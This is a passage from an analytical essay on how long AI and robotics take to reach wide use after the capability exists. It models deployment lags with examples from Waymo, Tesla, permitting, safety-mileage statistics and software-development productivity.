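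The second group starts from what happens after the capability arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit how quickly it affects society, which continues the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*. They give no date. They also do not want to keep every delay, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case in which defending the status quo holds back a safer technology.

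Both forecasts could be right. A laboratory that builds an automated researcher can put it to work the same week, because the laboratory is also the customer and needs no road permit or delivery app. AI research might therefore have the shortest deployment lag of any field, and could progress very fast while taxis and warehouses change slowly.

The groups also disagree about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. But a company's research can speed up greatly before any agent can write a good paper alone, so these rejections do not refute METR's estimate. They are better evidence against the further step, in which a laboratory no longer needs its researchers.

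### Adding the deployment lag

A forecast of wide use needs two numbers:

date of wide use = date of deployable capability + deployment lag.

Waymo's first date is roughly October 2020, when it opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. The lag depends on the definition of wide use. If Uber and Lyft together provide about 3.3 billion rides a year in the United States, Waymo's 26 million would have to grow almost 13-fold to reach 10% of that total. The table counts from May 2026 and assumes the total stays the same.

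| Growth in Waymo's rides | 10% of rides | Half of rides |
|---|---|---|
| 38% a year | 2034 | 2039 |
| 50% a year | 2032 | 2036 |
| 100% a year | 2030 | 2032 |

The slowest rate is the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket over eight years, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. The middle rate is the growth in Waymo's rides in California in the year to September, based on Hubbard's figures. The fastest is roughly the growth rate of Waymo's national fleet, which rose from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to at least 3,800. Even at that rate, Waymo would take more than nine years from its start in Phoenix to reach a tenth of the market.

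The lag usually includes several steps, and their order determines how much an earlier capability date helps. Suppose that, besides a working machine, wide use requires three years for regulators to write rules and grant permits, four years for manufacturers to build factories, and five years for customers to reorganise their work. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows when all three steps would be complete.

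| How the steps run | Machine works in 2030 | Machine works in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, starting when the machine works | 2042 | 2039 |
| Side by side, starting when the machine works | 2035 | 2032 |
| Side by side, starting in 2027 in both cases | 2032 | 2032 |

In the first two rows, getting the machine three years earlier brings wide use three years earlier, while doing the steps side by side saves seven years. In the last row, an earlier machine makes no difference because the customers wouldn't be ready for it yet. But if the machine worked only in 2035, wide use would also slip to 2035.

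Real services mix these patterns. Companies can usually get a permit, and build the safe driving record that supports it, only after they have the machine. But in San Diego, Waymo prepared its service while it waited for approval. If it had started preparing only after it got the permit, and had spent as long on it as in Los Angeles, San Diego would have taken 522 days instead of 327. Part of the difference may be because Waymo started small there.

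Companies can start building factories before the software is ready, if investors accept the risk. Tesla announced in November that it would expand its Berlin plant to build up to a million Cybercabs a year, with production starting in 2029, 凤凰网 reports. If its software could drive safely everywhere in 2027, those cars would still be two years away. Tesla plans to free some capacity in Texas earlier by ending production of the Cybertruck, its pickup, by late summer 2027. It could also use customers' cars, which would make having the software ready in 2027 much more valuable.

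Kokotajlo's revisions this year would greatly change a forecast of wide use if adoption lagged capability by one year, but only slightly if it lagged by 12. Capability dates get most of the attention, partly because researchers can measure progress towards them with benchmarks. For many kinds of automation, though, better estimates of the lag would improve the forecast more.

### Does office work follow the same pattern?

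Chat assistants spread far faster than any robot, partly because people already owned the phones and computers needed to use them. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, The Irish Times reports, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A company can start using a chatbot with a monthly subscription, whereas a robotic warehouse may need years of planning. A faulty humanoid robot can also injure the person next to it, while a chatbot that invents a figure can embarrass a company or lose it money.

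These differences make early adoption much quicker in offices, since there is no fleet to build and the software runs the same way in every city. But the number of users does not measure how much work the software has taken over, because it includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a week.

Software development is a better test, because the tools are good and programmers adopted them early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

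The economists' idea of complementary steps can explain a gap of this size. Suppose that a 180% rise in activity means programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, and that every other step in a release takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30% if writing code had originally taken about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the original time would remain.

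The calculation is rough because 180% is the highest estimate and some of the extra activity may be small changes or code that nobody needed. Ars Technica attributed the gap in such a study to human review, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If so, reviewers have much the same role as the rescue crew of a robot fleet. If a person has to read every change, review work grows with the amount of code, and the tool saves less time than it seems to. If the code became reliable enough for people to check only one change in ten, the reviewers could handle ten times as many changes.

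The downloads suggest that developers may have released more software than people wanted, which would be a further limit similar to Serve's lack of paid work. This evidence is weaker because new programs take time to find users and companies write a lot of software for themselves that nobody downloads.

As in the physical cases, speeding up one step of office work therefore has limited effects until people change the other steps. The physical cases are a weaker guide to how long those changes take. A software company can change its review rules in a week because it doesn't have to build anything first, but a profession with legal duties may be slower. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice, which better software would not lift by itself.

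### Could AI shorten its own deployment lag?

The best argument against expecting similar delays in future is that people did the work of overcoming these ones. If AI can do almost everything that top experts do, it can also design the robots, write the permit applications, plan the new factory layout and run the fleet. Kapoor and colleagues describe, and reject, the view that a superintelligent AI would remove every such obstacle. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI will have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution. That forecast leaves only a few years for deployment after the capability arrives.

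The reply is strongest for constraints that come from a lack of skill. Brooks predicts that robots' hands will remain pathetic beside human hands beyond 2036, partly because widely deployed robot hands have not improved in 40 years, and partly because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. If AI takes over the research in 2027, the past 40 years will be a poor guide to the next ten. Better researchers might also notice sooner which data they need, but they would still have to collect much of it with real robots handling real objects, and each robot can collect only a limited amount per day.

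AI could also improve the running of a fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They sometimes sent staff requests to confirm what to do, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars added to the congestion. Software that handled these junctions without human confirmation would have removed the queue of requests, and Waymo began updating its cars to do more of this. But Waymo also pays people about $20 a time to close a door that a passenger has left open, according to Brooks. Better planning software would not solve that problem, although a differently designed car might.

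Permits are harder to speed up with AI. Waymo's own paperwork took up 82 of the 266 days between its two approvals for San Diego, so an AI that did this work instantly would have cut the wait by less than a third. The CPUC's staff could also use AI to read applications, but the agency would first have to decide that it trusted the AI's judgment, and that adoption decision would take time too. If only the companies use AI, the queue might grow, because staff would have more applications to read.

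Safety evidence also takes time, because it requires many miles of driving. To be 95% confident that a driverless fleet causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, its operator would need about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's 3,800 cars would take a little over a year to drive that far at the company's California rate of 170 miles per car per day. A fleet of 100 cars would take 40 years. Greater intelligence does not reduce the number of miles required. A larger fleet covers them sooner but exposes more people to any danger before the result is known.

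Simulation could replace some of those miles if regulators trusted it, but they would need real miles to check it. Medicine has the same difficulty with clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials may limit how quickly AI produces new treatments, but they want researchers to ask how much of the testing a computer could do and how regulators could work faster. A trial that follows patients for five years can be shortened only if someone finds an earlier sign of success that doctors trust.

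Some delays come from other people's right to refuse. Toronto's council banned delivery robots because of their effect on people who use the pavements, and a better application would not have removed that objection. Serve and Uber disagreed over which orders robots should get and who could change the rules. Even with excellent AI advisers, the two companies could still have wanted different terms.

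How much AI shortens the lag between a machine becoming deployable and coming into wide use depends on how much of that lag AI can speed up. Suppose the lag would be ten years without AI's help, and AI makes the steps it can speed up ten times as fast. If those steps account for 80% of the lag, it shrinks to 2.8 years. If they account for only 40%, it shrinks to 6.4 years, and making those steps ten times faster again would save less than five more months. A machine that became deployable in 2028 would be in wide use around 2031 in the first case and 2034 in the second, instead of 2038.
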